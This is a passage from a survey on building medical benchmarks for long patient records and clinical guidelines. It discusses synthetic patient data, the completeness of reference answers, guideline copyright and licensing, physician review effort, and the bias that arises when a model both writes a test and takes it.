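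PhysioNet does not allow researchers to publish individual MIMIC notes without the patient's explicit consent, and it recommends creating synthetic examples instead. A reader of a paper therefore needs access to the data to check whether a model misread a note. One advantage of these restrictions is that the notes and questions are less likely to end up in a model's training data.

MedLoCoMo turns MIMIC histories into conversations in an attempt to make them easier to share. For each hospital admission, an open model, Qwen3-235B, wrote a conversation between a doctor and the patient based on the discharge summary, radiology reports, diagnoses, procedures and microbiology results. It also summarized each admission, and it received that summary when writing the next conversation so that the story stayed consistent. Patients have about 30 admissions on average.

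The *MedLoCoMo* conversations are openly available, so anyone can test a closed model on them, and the paper reports results for GPT-5.1. It is unclear whether releasing them openly fits PhysioNet's guidelines, because conversations written from MIMIC notes look like a derived dataset, which PhysioNet says should be shared under the original agreement. The paper's ethics statement says users should treat the conversations as sensitive medical data.

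*MedLoCoMo* also describes its release inconsistently. According to the ethics statement, it does not redistribute raw MIMIC notes. But an appendix lists each admission's "formed packet" among the released files, and the paper defines a packet as containing the discharge notes. A team that wants to use the benchmark should check what the files contain before sending them to a company.

Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. People compared about 50 of the conversations with their source packets and found no errors. But a sample of 50 with no errors is compatible with an error rate as high as 6% across the nearly 3,000 conversations. The paper lists audits aimed at clinicians as future work.

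The dialogues are a reasonable test of whether a model can connect events across admissions, but even when they are accurate, they don't test well whether it can cope with messy notes. Medical records often include pasted copies of earlier examinations and tables of 40 laboratory results, which don't appear in a conversation between a doctor and a patient. A model could follow the conversation well and still be misled by a record that repeats a false penicillin allergy fifteen times.

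### Why a real chart is an incomplete answer key

All three approaches start from real records, so their reference answers depend on what somebody wrote down. Park and colleagues point out that clinicians make documentation errors, notes go missing, and diagnosis codes are inconsistent. When a model's answer differs from the reference, it may be impossible to tell whether the model or the record is wrong.

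Some gaps do little harm. If the woman bought an antibiotic on holiday and never told her doctor, a reference answer that leaves it out is medically incomplete. But the test is still fair, because no model could have found the drug in her record.

A worse problem occurs when the reference answer misses a fact that is in the record. If its writer overlooked a clinic letter ruling out a patient's penicillin allergy, a model that found the letter would lose marks for a correct answer. This becomes more likely as the number of notes grows, because the writer has to read them all.

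A test can also leave out part of the record. BRIE includes only clinical notes, and Cahoon and colleagues say that adding laboratory results, medication records and vital signs would make it more realistic. The intensive care note, for example, left out an ampicillin order. If a test had only the notes, the reference answer and the model's reply could both omit the drug, and the reply would still get full marks.

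Careful wording solves part of the problem. The notes may not list every antibiotic a patient has taken, so the builder can ask which antibiotics are recorded in the notes instead of which ones she has taken. This doesn't help with testing diagnosis, where the builder needs to know what was really wrong with the patient.

### How Synthetic Hospital builds a patient

For Synthetic Hospital, Park and colleagues decided each patient's diagnoses before producing the record. They did this in five stages for 1,268 patients and 5,602 encounters.

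The raw material is practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the US. Each question describes a patient in a short passage, called a vignette, and asks for something such as the diagnosis. In the first stage, software converted 7,003 of these questions, along with about 54,000 facts from flashcards and reference documents, into a common format. Patient 1973 comes from three questions:

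- A 52-year-old man with diabetes has abdominal pain and shock. The diagnosis is a perforated appendix with septic shock.
- A 58-year-old man with diabetes is urinating heavily and confused. He has a hyperosmolar crisis, in which very high blood sugar causes severe dehydration.
- A 58-year-old man with diabetes and kidney disease has a fever and too much carbon dioxide in his blood. The diagnosis is acute respiratory failure.

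In the second stage, the language model Kimi 2.5 listed the diagnoses and findings in each question. For the man with the hyperosmolar crisis, it listed 26 findings, including heavy urination and his use of metformin, a diabetes drug. Software matched these items to standard medical code lists and linked them in a knowledge graph, a network that records which findings go with which diagnoses. Kimi also divided each vignette into the sections of a medical note and was told to copy the text word for word.

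The third stage combined questions into patients. Software grouped questions about people of the same sex and similar age, as long as each new question shared a diagnosis with at least one already in the group. The three men all had type 2 diabetes and sudden kidney injury, so they became one patient. Kimi then invented a background for him, including high blood pressure and six regular medications, and put the appendicitis first, the hyperosmolar crisis eight months later, and the respiratory failure eight months after that. To connect the visits, software added earlier diagnoses to the later notes, and Kimi rewrote the patient's history in those notes to mention previous visits.

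The fourth stage produced the reference answers, almost all directly from the graph. For patient 1973, the reference list of diagnoses contains exactly the three answers to the original questions. In other tasks, a model has to summarise his record, rank its sections by relevance, or work out why a doctor ordered a scan. In the fifth stage, Park and colleagues loaded the records into a simulated hospital system, so that a model can search for information as it would in a real one.

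With this design, a mistake in Kimi's prose cannot change most of the reference answers. But Kimi also helped build the graph, and that work had limited checks. The software accepted a diagnosis code suggested by Kimi if it was a valid billing code, which happened for 83% of diagnosis mentions. This check catches invented codes but not real codes for the wrong disease.

A physician's check of the graph is more reassuring. The physician listed 119 relationships between diagnoses that the graph should contain, such as the one between diabetes and chronic kidney disease, and 111 of them (93%) were there. However, Park and colleagues had added 15 of those 111 based on a physician's judgement, and without these the figure would be 81%. The researchers have not yet measured how many wrong links the graph contains.

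The background that Kimi invented for Patient 1973 includes a previous appendectomy (removal of the appendix), yet his first visit is for a perforated appendix. Appendicitis can occasionally occur in the stump left after surgery, and the reference answer for his scan lists this as a possibility, but his reference diagnosis is ordinary perforated appendicitis. A model that questioned this diagnosis because of the earlier operation would be reasoning well but could lose marks.

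The answer key is incomplete in other ways. Patient 1973's reference summary is limited to 20 findings, all of which come from his first two visits. A summary could therefore leave out his respiratory failure, the most recent and most severe of his three diagnoses, and still get full marks. His diabetes and chronic kidney disease are also missing from the reference list of diagnoses, although a model neither gains nor loses marks for including them.

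### Whether doctors can tell the records apart

To test whether the synthetic records were realistic, Park and colleagues asked ten physicians to label the same ten records, five synthetic and five from MIMIC-IV, as real or synthetic. The physicians were right in 53 of 100 judgements, about the rate expected from guessing. They also disagreed with one another about which records looked real, so there was probably no obvious giveaway.

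That is encouraging, but the study was small. The 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 63%, so physicians' true accuracy could plausibly be well above 50%. If it were 60%, a study with 100 independent judgements would fail to distinguish it from guessing about half the time. With only five real patients, the result may also depend on which five the researchers picked.

A more important limitation is that the physicians saw the real records only after Park and colleagues had converted them to Synthetic Hospital's format. Without this conversion, the layout would have revealed which records were real. Software rearranged the notes into the same sections as the synthetic ones, spelled out abbreviated laboratory test names, filled in or removed blanks left by de-identification, and cut radiology reports down to their conclusions. It also removed the doctors' assessments and plans and dropped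 later admissions from records that were too long. The wording of the remaining clinical text stayed the same.

The conversion made the comparison fairer but removed much of what makes real records hard to read. The real records contained only discharge notes, admission details and radiology reports, without the daily progress notes and phone messages that fill a hospital chart. The study therefore supports the claim that the medical content of the synthetic records is believable in a tidy format, but it does not show that the records are as long, repetitive or disorganised as real ones.

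Synthetic Hospital's records are much shorter than BRIE's. Each patient has at most eight notes, one per encounter, while a typical BRIE patient has 400. The woman's phone note would be far easier to find among eight notes, so Synthetic Hospital is a better test of diagnosis and summarising than of searching a long record.

Park and colleagues acknowledge several other limits, including that they did not deliberately add gaps, contradictions or documentation errors to Synthetic Hospital's records. This weakens one of the main arguments for inventing patients, since knowing the full truth is most useful when the record leaves some of it out. For example, a builder could decide that the woman stopped taking clarithromycin after three days, leave that out of her notes, and see whether a model assumes she finished the course.

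The mix of patients also reflects what examiners like to ask about. Park and colleagues warn that rare diseases and unusual presentations may be under-represented. An exam vignette has to include enough information to reach the answer, whereas a real patient may arrive with vague symptoms and leave without a diagnosis.

### Problems with using exam questions

Using exam questions avoids exposing patients' private information, but it may let models answer from memory. The questions came from public sources, so some models have probably seen them in training, along with the correct answers. Much of the text in the synthetic records is copied from the vignettes, so a model might recognise the man with abdominal pain and shock and remember that the answer was a perforated appendix.

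Park and colleagues keep the reference answers for 268 patients private, which stops developers from training on them. Keeping the answers private does not help if a model has already learned the original questions. Memorization could still raise some scores, but it is not enough for full marks, since the best of the ten models scored only 0.73 out of 1 on listing diagnoses.

To check whether Kimi had an advantage on records it had written, they had GPT 5.3 rewrite the records of 100 patients without changing the medical facts, then tested four models on both versions. Scores for listing diagnoses changed by no more than 0.025. They should have dropped more if the models had been relying on the exact wording of the exam questions, but a model might recognise a familiar case even in new words. A stronger test for memorisation would be to change a key fact in the vignette so that the remembered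 answer becomes wrong.

Copyright is a separate issue. Park and colleagues describe their sources as publicly available, but people who can read a question online do not necessarily have the right to copy and redistribute it. Exam publishers sell practice questions, and people who post flashcards do not always own the text. Before building on the synthetic records, a team should find out where the questions came from and what their licences allow, as it would for a clinical guideline.

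## Obtaining guideline text: copyright and licences

A team may need permission to use a medical guideline in a public test, even though guidelines contain no private patient information and many are free to read online. A medical society or government body usually owns the copyright, and its website's terms of use may be stricter than copyright law.

A doctor looking up the next antibiotic for the woman with *H. pylori* only has to read the guideline. A team building a test also uses the text in several other ways, each of which may need permission.

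| What the team does | Why it may need permission |
|---|---|
| Saves the guideline and converts it to plain text | Copyright owners control copying, including digital copies |
| Gives the text to a model | This makes another copy, often on a company's server, and some publishers forbid AI use in their terms |
| Writes questions and reference answers from the text | Questions that closely follow the guideline's wording or structure may count as an adaptation, which the owner also controls |
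| Publishes the test together with the text | Owners control distribution, including putting a work online |

Copyright protects the way a guideline expresses its advice, not the medical facts in it. Anyone can write a question about which antibiotics to give after clarithromycin has failed, and answer it in their own words. Reproducing a complete treatment table or decision tree is riskier, because copyright can also protect how the publisher selected and arranged the contents. Copyright is the biggest problem for tests that give the model the full document, because they need every page.

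### What the publishers allow

NCCN, the American publisher of cancer guidelines, has some of the strictest terms. Readers have to register, and the *End User License Agreement*, as it stood in February 2025, lets them view the guidelines for their own non-commercial education or information. Without a separate written agreement, they may not copy or adapt the text, or use it in the "development, testing, training" of AI. A team therefore needs permission even if it only wants to test a model. NCCN can change these terms at any time, so a team should read the current agreement before making plans.

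In its December 2025 answers to common questions, NCCN states that it generally charges no fee for permission to use its content non-commercially and gives its first feedback on requests within ten business days. But approved materials have to cite the latest version of a guideline, and NCCN updates every guideline each year. Because a benchmark needs a fixed edition to keep scores from different years comparable, a team would have to negotiate an exception.

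NICE's open content licence lets people in the UK copy and publish its guidance for free, even commercially, but the licence excludes AI use. According to NICE's *Use of our content in the UK form*, anyone who wants to use its content for AI needs written permission and a signed licence, and NICE charges a fee if the use is international. How to apply is less clear. In April 2026, NICE told AI users that they had to get the text through its API, but by July its licence page also gave an email address for other AI requests.

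Two other conditions in the NICE licence affect test builders. Users may not change the wording of a recommendation, so a team would need specific permission to alter a dose and see which version a model reports, which is one way to tell whether it is reading the guideline or answering from memory. The licence also does not cover the longer "full" versions of guidelines that NICE commissioned from outside centres, which could be good material for a test of long documents.

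The World Health Organization (WHO) is far more permissive. According to WHO's *Copyright, Licensing and Permissions*, its publications carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, translate, adapt and redistribute them for non-commercial purposes. Users must credit WHO and release any adaptation under the same or a similar licence. The terms have no separate rule about AI. Commercial use requires permission, so a company testing its own product should ask first. Tables and figures that WHO borrowed from other publishers may also need permission. WHO has used this licence since 11 November 2016 and considers requests to translate and publish older works case by case.

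Specialty societies tend to require permission for each use. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) publishes its guidelines for personal and educational use and forbids reproducing any part without written permission. It has a separate licence for AI, which may be free for research at eligible institutions. Applicants declare their own status, and the ESC may charge fees retroactively if a declaration is false.

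For non-educational use, the American Heart Association's *Guidelines for use of Guidelines and Statements Material* sets a fee of $550 for each table, figure or excerpt of at least 300 words. Five tables from a guideline written jointly with the American College of Cardiology would cost $2,880 for electronic use, including $130 in other fees. Using more than five tables or figures from one guideline requires a licensing agreement, so the document doesn't give a price for a complete guideline.

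### Why the terms of use matter separately

Copyright law applies to everyone, while terms of use apply only to people who have agreed to them. The difference matters most when researchers write questions without copying any text. A researcher who registers with NCCN and writes questions about a guideline in their own words may not infringe copyright, but using the guideline "in connection with" AI testing could still break the agreement they accepted.

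Whether a court will enforce the terms also depends on how the reader agreed to them. NCCN readers accept the terms by clicking a button, among other ways, while ESC treats anyone who downloads a document as having accepted its conditions. A court may be less willing to enforce terms that a reader never clicked on or saw. The outcome depends on the country and the facts, so this is a question for a lawyer.

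### Research exceptions in the UK, the EU and the US

Copyright law allows some research without the owner's permission. These exceptions can help a team run a test, but they help much less with publishing it.

In the UK, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets people copy a work they can lawfully access in order to analyse it by computer, provided the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Publishers cannot prevent this copying by contract, because the Act makes such terms unenforceable. Researchers may not transfer their copy to anyone else without permission, so the exception does not let them publish the guideline text. Sending the text to a company's model might also count as a transfer. The British government has consulted on changing copyright law for AI, so a team should check the current version of the Act.

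The European Union has two exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing digital text automatically to produce information such as patterns and trends. Both are in Directive 2019/790:

- Article 3 covers scientific research by universities and other research organisations, as well as cultural institutions such as libraries. Publishers cannot override it by contract.
- Article 4 covers everyone, including companies, but publishers can opt out.

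ESC's AI licensing page cites the Directive and acknowledges that non-commercial research may be exempt, but says that ESC has opted out and requires explicit permission for AI applications. Under the Directive, an opt-out affects only Article 4, so a university that qualifies under Article 3 may be able to copy an ESC guideline for research without a licence. It is unclear whether asking a model questions about a guideline counts as mining it. Neither article allows a team to put the guideline online for others.

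The United States has no specific exception for this kind of research, but section 107 of the Copyright Act allows "fair use", which courts judge case by case. They consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Non-commercial research favours a finding of fair use, but copying a complete guideline makes one less likely. A publisher that already sells licences for AI could also argue that unlicensed use deprives it of income. American copyright law has no equivalent of the British rule on contracts, so a researcher whose copying is fair use could still breach NCCN's terms.

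### Companies that have the text

In November 2025, NCCN licensed its guidelines to OpenEvidence, a company that runs an AI search tool for clinicians. The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform* describes a plan to let doctors search the guidelines in ordinary language, with links to the source documents. OpenEvidence also has content from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA journals and the American Diabetes Association. In May 2025, NCCN's *Health Information Technology Licenses* already listed dozens of companies with licences, including Epic and Oracle, which both sell patient record systems.

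A company can therefore have guideline text that independent testers are not free to use. Doctors could ask OpenEvidence about a cancer patient and check the reply against the NCCN guideline, but they would need NCCN's permission to publish the passages that justified their scores or to give the same text to a rival model. Without testing a rival on the same text, they couldn't tell whether OpenEvidence did well because it had a better model or because it had the guideline. OpenEvidence may be able to run that test itself, depending on its contract, but outsiders couldn't easily repeat it.

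### MedGUIDE

*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark built from NCCN guidelines, and making it involved nearly every act in the table above. Li and colleagues started with 55 decision trees covering 17 kinds of cancer. They converted each tree into structured text and used GPT-4o to list every route from the first decision to a final recommendation. Fourteen models then wrote descriptions of patients who fitted those routes. For each question, the model being tested must choose the patient's next step from the endpoints of the same tree. Li and colleagues generated 16,000 questions, kept 7,747 after quality checks, and released them online.

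Li and colleagues note in the MedGUIDE paper that NCCN's guidelines are behind a login portal, which limits how directly a model can take them in. They do not say whether they asked for permission to use the guidelines. They may have had it, because NCCN can agree to such uses separately and researchers do not always report these agreements. Anyone building on MedGUIDE should ask its creators and NCCN what any permission covers.

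The missing text also affects who can repeat the results. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) had the highest accuracy from memory, 64%, and reached 77% when Li and colleagues added the relevant decision tree to the question. Other teams can repeat the first test with the published questions alone, but for the second they also need the trees, which are NCCN's content. The second test also gives the model only one tree at a time, not a complete cancer guideline.

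The questions also need checking before anyone reuses them. Six annotators, one a medical student and the others from biology and population health, rated 500 questions for clinical quality, and a model trained on their ratings scored the rest. In one of the paper's own examples, the question asks for the next step, but the patient description already contains the correct answer: "the plan is to initiate arsenic trioxide".

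A similar project, *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), faced limits on patient records as well. The team used OpenAI's o3 to extract NCCN's decision tree for the most common type of lung cancer. Thirteen oncologists then spent more than 130 hours tracing the routes of 121 real patients through it. The team had no licence to release those patients' records, so it published its code and a set of synthetic patients. Outsiders therefore cannot use the real cases that the oncologists labelled, which are the most valuable part of the work.

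### Using guidelines with open licences

The simplest solution is to choose guidelines that the publisher allows people to share. Besides WHO guidelines, these include most documents on the British government's website and guidance written by US federal employees, such as staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Guidance written by federal employees has no copyright protection in the United States.

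Swiss-led researchers gathered about 47,000 guideline documents from 17 sources for Meditron, an open medical model released in 2023. They published about 37,000 of the documents, from the nine sources they identified as allowing redistribution. The other eight publishers refused or left the matter unclear. Specialists rely on some of these publishers, so an open collection is not a representative sample of medical guidelines.

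The Meditron collection includes documents from WHO, the CDC and NICE. A team that downloads it today should still check each publisher's current terms, because a licence label attached to the dataset in 2023 may not match what NICE, for example, allows in late 2026. The text is also several years old, so some of the recommendations will be out of date.

GGPONC, a collection of German cancer guidelines first released in 2020, avoided some of this uncertainty because staff of the guidelines' publisher, the German Guideline Program in Oncology, helped create it. Researchers apply to the programme for access. The collection was designed for language-processing tasks such as recognising the names of diseases and treatments, so a team testing how models answer questions about long documents would have to add its own questions. The team would also have to confirm that the access terms allow it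 to send the text to a hosted model.

### Publishing questions without the guideline

A team can also release its questions and tell users where to find the guideline. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) released 222 questions about guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association, each drawn from a particular subsection. *cpgQA-DE* (Schwietering and Lichtner, 2026) released 200 questions about German guidelines, each with a short supporting excerpt, a page number and a link. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) shared enough data for others to recompute its results "without redistributing copyrighted clinical-guideline text".

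This approach avoids republishing whole documents, but the team still has to copy the guideline to write the questions and give it to a model to run the test. Everyone who repeats the test also has to copy the guideline and may need permission to do so.

A link may also lead to a different edition a year later. *GUIDE* (2026) lists the 14 NICE guidelines it used by title and reference number, but NICE often keeps the same number when it revises a guideline. Test builders should therefore give the date of the edition and a hash (a short code, calculated from the text, that changes if even one character does). As of December 2024, NCCN also required written consent for links to any page except its homepage.

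Projects outside clinical guidelines have made text easier to obtain by providing software that rebuilds it. *RefinedGAW* (2026) provides an index of German academic web pages, with web addresses, hashes and other information about each document. Users run a tool that downloads whatever is still public and checks it against the hashes. The open licence covers this index but not the documents. The check is less reliable for PDFs, the format of many guidelines, because software that reads page images can produce slightly different text each time.

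*PlainPairs* (2026), a collection of American medicine labels, stores facts about each label in one layer and the text in another. About 11% of its 35,177 labels contain a copyright mark. The creator did not know whether those marks limit reuse, so the first version leaves out the text of the marked labels but keeps their records. Companies and readers can also ask for a text to be removed. A guideline benchmark could use the same design, with full text for WHO documents and only questions and hashes for NCCN ones.

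Leaving out the guideline text makes errors harder to investigate. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) includes 160 published questions and 627 records built from four ESC guidelines. The researchers checked every table and figure against the original by hand before publication. A reader who thinks a model's answer was marked wrongly can look up the relevant record. If the paper had only linked to the guidelines, the reader would first have to find the right edition and passage.

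### Getting a licence or writing a new guideline

If a test has to use a particular guideline, the team can ask for a licence. This is practical for one or two documents, especially since NCCN and ESC might not charge for non-commercial research. It is impractical for a benchmark like CPGBench, which covers 3,418 guidelines (*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, 2026). A licence may also cover only the team that signed it, so the team should ask in its application whether other researchers may receive the text and run the test.

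Alternatively, clinicians can invent a guideline. It could have the same kinds of branches and exceptions as a real *H. pylori* guideline but recommend different regimens. No model could have memorised it before its release, so a correct answer would have to come from the text provided. The team could also change a dose or add a contradictory footnote without asking for permission.

The main drawback of inventing a guideline is that clinicians would need a long time to write a hundred realistic pages. A model's draft would probably be tidier than a document that committees have revised for years. A test on an invented guideline can show whether a model follows the text it receives, but not how well it handles the guideline a hospital uses. The team should label every page as fictional, because someone may find the document online and mistake it for medical advice.

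### A checklist for one guideline

Suppose a British university team wants to test several hosted models on NICE's guideline about indigestion and reflux (CG184), which includes its advice on *H. pylori*. The team plans to publish 50 questions that anyone in the world can download. It should take these steps before clinicians start writing, so that a refusal does not waste their work:

1. Record the guideline's title, reference number and date of last update. Check whether any part belongs to someone else. For example, NICE cannot license text from the British National Formulary, a standard reference on medicines.
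2. List everything the team will do with the text, including storing it, sending it to named companies, quoting it in reference answers and sharing it with other researchers.
3. Compare that list with NICE's current terms and save a dated copy of them. The open licence covers copying and publishing in the UK but not the use of AI or a worldwide release.
4. Apply for an AI licence. NICE asks applicants how they will use AI, how they will use the outputs and where those will be available. The team should state that the release is worldwide, which may mean a fee, and ask whether other researchers will need their own licences.
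5. Ask for permission to keep using this edition after NICE updates the guideline, and to alter recommendations if the test requires it.
6. Ask the university's lawyers whether section 29A covers any of the work. It may cover analysis on the team's own computers, but it does not cover publishing the text.
7. Check whether each model's provider will store the text or train on it, and choose settings that comply with the licence.
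8. Publish only what the licence allows, with NICE's required attribution and disclaimer. If it does not allow the full text, give the section number for each question, the edition date and a hash.
9. If NICE refuses or the fee is too high, use a WHO guideline or write an original one.

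## Writing the questions and the reference answers

Clinicians can write the questions and reference answers from scratch, or a language model can draft them for clinicians to check. Researchers at Stanford have tried both approaches on long patient records.

### When clinicians write everything

For *MedAlign*, Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) asked 15 clinicians from seven specialties to imagine an AI assistant that could read patient records, and to write instructions for it that would make a typical working day easier, such as "Has she ever been on a statin before?" The clinicians submitted 1,314 instructions through an online form, and 983 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. About two-thirds were requests to find or summarise something in the record.

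The clinicians wrote these instructions without looking at any patient's record. This let more of them take part without giving them access to private data, but the researchers then had to find a patient to fit each instruction. For the 407 instructions that applied to patients in general, the researchers ran a keyword search across the records of 77,200 patients. At least one of the top five results was relevant for 303 instructions (74%), and the researchers discarded the other instructions.

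Some instructions were probably still paired with unsuitable records. One of the 303 instructions is to prioritise a list of draft reports on the day's chest X-rays. All six model set-ups in the study failed this instruction, but this is weak evidence about the models because a single patient's record is unlikely to contain such a list.

A clinician then read each matched record and wrote a short answer, as if the question had come on the date of the record's last entry. The 303 answers cover 276 patients, whose records had a median length of about 64,000 tokens. Fleming and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing one patient's record to answer such questions can take 30 minutes or more, not counting the time to write the answer.

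Even careful experts write different answers. Three clinicians answered the statin question for the same patient. One listed four statins and the side effects of each. Another listed two and said that they had caused muscle pain and hadn't worked. The third named only the same two. A model that names those two drugs gives a perfect answer if the third clinician's answer is the reference, but misses half the drugs if the first clinician's is.

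Medical students are easier to recruit than doctors, but they also need a lot of time. In *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (Raghavan, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2018), 11 medical students worked on 71 patient records over 11 months. They wrote 5,696 questions but answered only 1,747 of them.

### How a model drafted BRIE

Cahoon and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write the first draft of BRIE. They chose a common task: a doctor is admitting a patient to hospital and needs to know the relevant history. For each patient, the drafting took five steps:

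1. **Extract the facts.** Gemini read all the notes from before the admission, in pieces of 20,000 characters, and turned them into a list of short, dated facts.
2. **Remove duplicates.** Gemini marked facts that repeated others on the list. In a sample of 25 patients, the first two steps reduced the average text from about 100,000 tokens to 33,000.
3. **Draft 15 questions.** Gemini received the list of facts and the admission note. It wrote each question with an answer and the facts that supported it. Some questions were about one event, either recent or more than two years old, and others were cross-encounter questions.
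4. **Reword them.** Gemini's first versions were often more detailed than a doctor's question would be, so it also wrote a more natural version of each.
5. **Keep ten.** Gemini selected the ten questions that were most relevant to the admission, had clear answers and covered different topics.

The admission note guided the choice of questions, but only facts from earlier notes could support an answer. Without this rule, some questions would have tested only whether a model could repeat the admitting doctor's summary.

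Suppose the woman with *H. pylori* goes into hospital with a bleeding ulcer. Her admission note mentions the ulcer and the old infection, so Gemini might generate the question, "How was her *H. pylori* treated, and did it clear?" The answer would have to come from the 2022 clinic note and the breath test that followed.

Text copied from older notes could introduce errors into the reference answers. Gemini was told to use the date of the note when a finding had no date of its own. A line saying "breath test positive", copied from 2022 into a 2025 note, could therefore become a second positive test in 2025. The next step might not remove it, because facts that differed only in their dates were to be kept. Unless a reviewer noticed, the reference answer could then include a test that never took place.

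### What the physicians found

Cahoon and colleagues started with 750 draft question-and-answer pairs. Fifteen physicians reviewed the drafts with access to the patient's complete chart. Two physicians independently judged each question, its answer and its supporting facts on 14 criteria. Setting aside 75 drafts with incomplete reviews left 675 pairs.

The physicians judged 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant but only 73.3% naturally phrased, and they could rewrite the awkward ones. They found 92.0% of the answers consistent with the chart and 89.8% complete.

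| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Two complete reviews | 675 |
| Question consistent with the chart | 660 |
| Question clinically relevant | 550 |
| At least one physician accepted the answer | 508 |
| Both physicians accepted the answer | 308 |

BRIE consists of the 508 pairs in the fourth row. For 200 of them, or 39%, one of the two physicians found something missing, irrelevant or unsupported in the answer. Cahoon and colleagues looked at 50 pairs on which the physicians disagreed and concluded that most disagreements were about how much detail to include. Their conclusion is plausible, given how differently three clinicians answered the statin question. But a team that wants to be stricter could also report scores on just the other 308 pairs.

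Reviewers can also notice a wrong fact more easily than a missing one. A physician can check that the woman took clarithromycin in 2022 by opening one note, but would have to search hundreds of notes to check that the answer leaves nothing out. If Gemini overlooked the phone note about metronidazole in the first step, the drug would not be on the list of facts, and nothing in the draft would prompt a reviewer to look for it. The physicians judged 99.7% of the lists of supporting facts complete, perhaps partly because gaps are hard to find.

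Reviewers found more to correct in an earlier test with much shorter documents. For *EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 drafted 1,000 questions about discharge summaries and three clinicians corrected them. No patient's summaries exceeded 7,000 tokens, so the clinicians could read everything. They removed 38 questions and changed the answers to 338 of the other 962 (35%), although some answers changed only because the clinicians had reworded the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a newer model and may have made fewer mistakes, but some of the difference could be due to errors that BRIE's reviewers missed.

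### How much expert time it takes

The 675 pairs received two reviews each, or 1,350 in total. Cahoon and colleagues do not report how long these took. If each took ten minutes, they would total 225 hours, or 15 hours per physician.

Published times suggest that ten minutes is a reasonable but rough guess. *Learning to Ask Like a Physician* (2022) cites a 2004 study in which physicians took an average of 8.3 minutes to answer one question from an electronic record. At that speed, the reviews would take 187 hours. Records were much shorter then, but BRIE's reviewers had a draft answer and a list of facts to start from. If each review took the 30 minutes that Fleming and colleagues cite for reading a record, the total would be 675 hours. Reviewers who judged all ten questions about a patient in one sitting could save time by reading the record only once.

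Checking only a sample takes less work. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), which tests models on long records in obstetrics and gynaecology, has 1,500 items. Three resident physicians (doctors training in the specialty) each checked the same random 100. Overall, 96 of the reference answers were correct, one was incorrect and three were uncertain.

| Test | Clinicians' work | Estimated time | What the work produced |
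|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlign | Reading records for 303 answers, at 30 minutes each | 152 hours, plus writing | 303 answers written by clinicians |
| BRIE | 1,350 reviews, at 10 minutes each | 225 hours | 508 checked questions and answers |
| *ObGynLongBench* | 300 reviews, at 10 minutes each | 50 hours | An estimate of the error rate across 1,500 items |

By these estimates, having a model write the drafts saved little time on the first version of BRIE. The 225 hours of physician time yielded 508 usable questions, or about 27 minutes each, close to the 30 minutes needed to read a record and answer a question from scratch. However, each BRIE question got two reviews, and writing answers by hand would take longer than reading alone. The larger saving should come later, if the team can generate new questions without checking them all again.

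Checking a sample of the answers takes much less work than checking all of them, but it leaves most of the mistakes in the test. If four of 100 sampled answers are wrong or uncertain, the rate across the whole test could still be nearly 10%, or almost 150 of the 1,500 answers, and nobody would know which ones. This matters more when a hospital wants to know why a model got a particular question wrong than when someone is comparing two models whose scores are far apart.

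### Refreshing the questions without clinicians

Cahoon and colleagues call BRIE a "living" benchmark. The physicians' reviews are meant to show that the software works, so that nobody has to check each new batch. To test this idea, they had Qwen 3.5 27B answer the 1,000 unchecked questions from 2026 admissions using two full-document methods and two retrieval methods.

The new questions were about as hard for Qwen as the old ones. Its average fact recall (the share of reference facts that an answer contains) was 0.70 on the new set and 0.73 on the old, checked set. A statistical test indicated that the new set was not easier by more than the researchers' chosen margin of five percentage points. Qwen also had the same weaknesses on both sets, including lower scores on cross-encounter questions.

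A similar average does not show that each new answer is right. Qwen also scored 0.73 on the full set of 675 drafts, which included the 167 that failed the physicians' review. Removing a quarter of the drafts made almost no difference to the average, so the average is a poor way to detect bad questions. (Most of the 167 were irrelevant rather than wrong, and a model can answer an irrelevant question perfectly well.)

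If Gemini made mistakes at the same rate as before, about 80 of the 1,000 new answers would be inconsistent with the chart and about 100 would be incomplete. About 160 of the questions would not be clinically relevant. Those rates could change as doctors write notes differently or as AI tools write more of them.

A sensible compromise is to check a random sample of every new batch. If two physicians each review the same 100 questions at ten minutes per question, the check takes about 33 hours of their combined time. The team should also repeat the full validation if it replaces Gemini 2.5 Pro with another model, because the physicians rated only Gemini's drafts.

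### When the model that wrote the test also takes it

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions for BRIE and was also one of the nine models that Cahoon and colleagues tested on it. Studies of other subjects have found that answering its own questions can raise a model's score.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then take their own and one another's tests. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score on the same test. They then compared this relative score with the model's relative score on a test written by people. On average, a model's relative score was higher on its own test than on the human-written one, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-written mathematics test would therefore score about 10% above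 average on its own.

Most of this advantage came from wrong reference answers. A model that makes a mistake when writing the answer key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the scorer then marks the wrong answer correct. These errors accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The rest came from models choosing topics they were good at and wording questions in a familiar style.

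Physicians checked BRIE's reference answers, which should limit the bias toward Gemini, but the check was weakest for missing facts. If Gemini missed the phone note about metronidazole when writing the reference answer, it may well miss it again when tested, and it would lose no points. Another model that found the note would get no credit for it. The bias could be larger in the 2026 questions, which no physician has checked.

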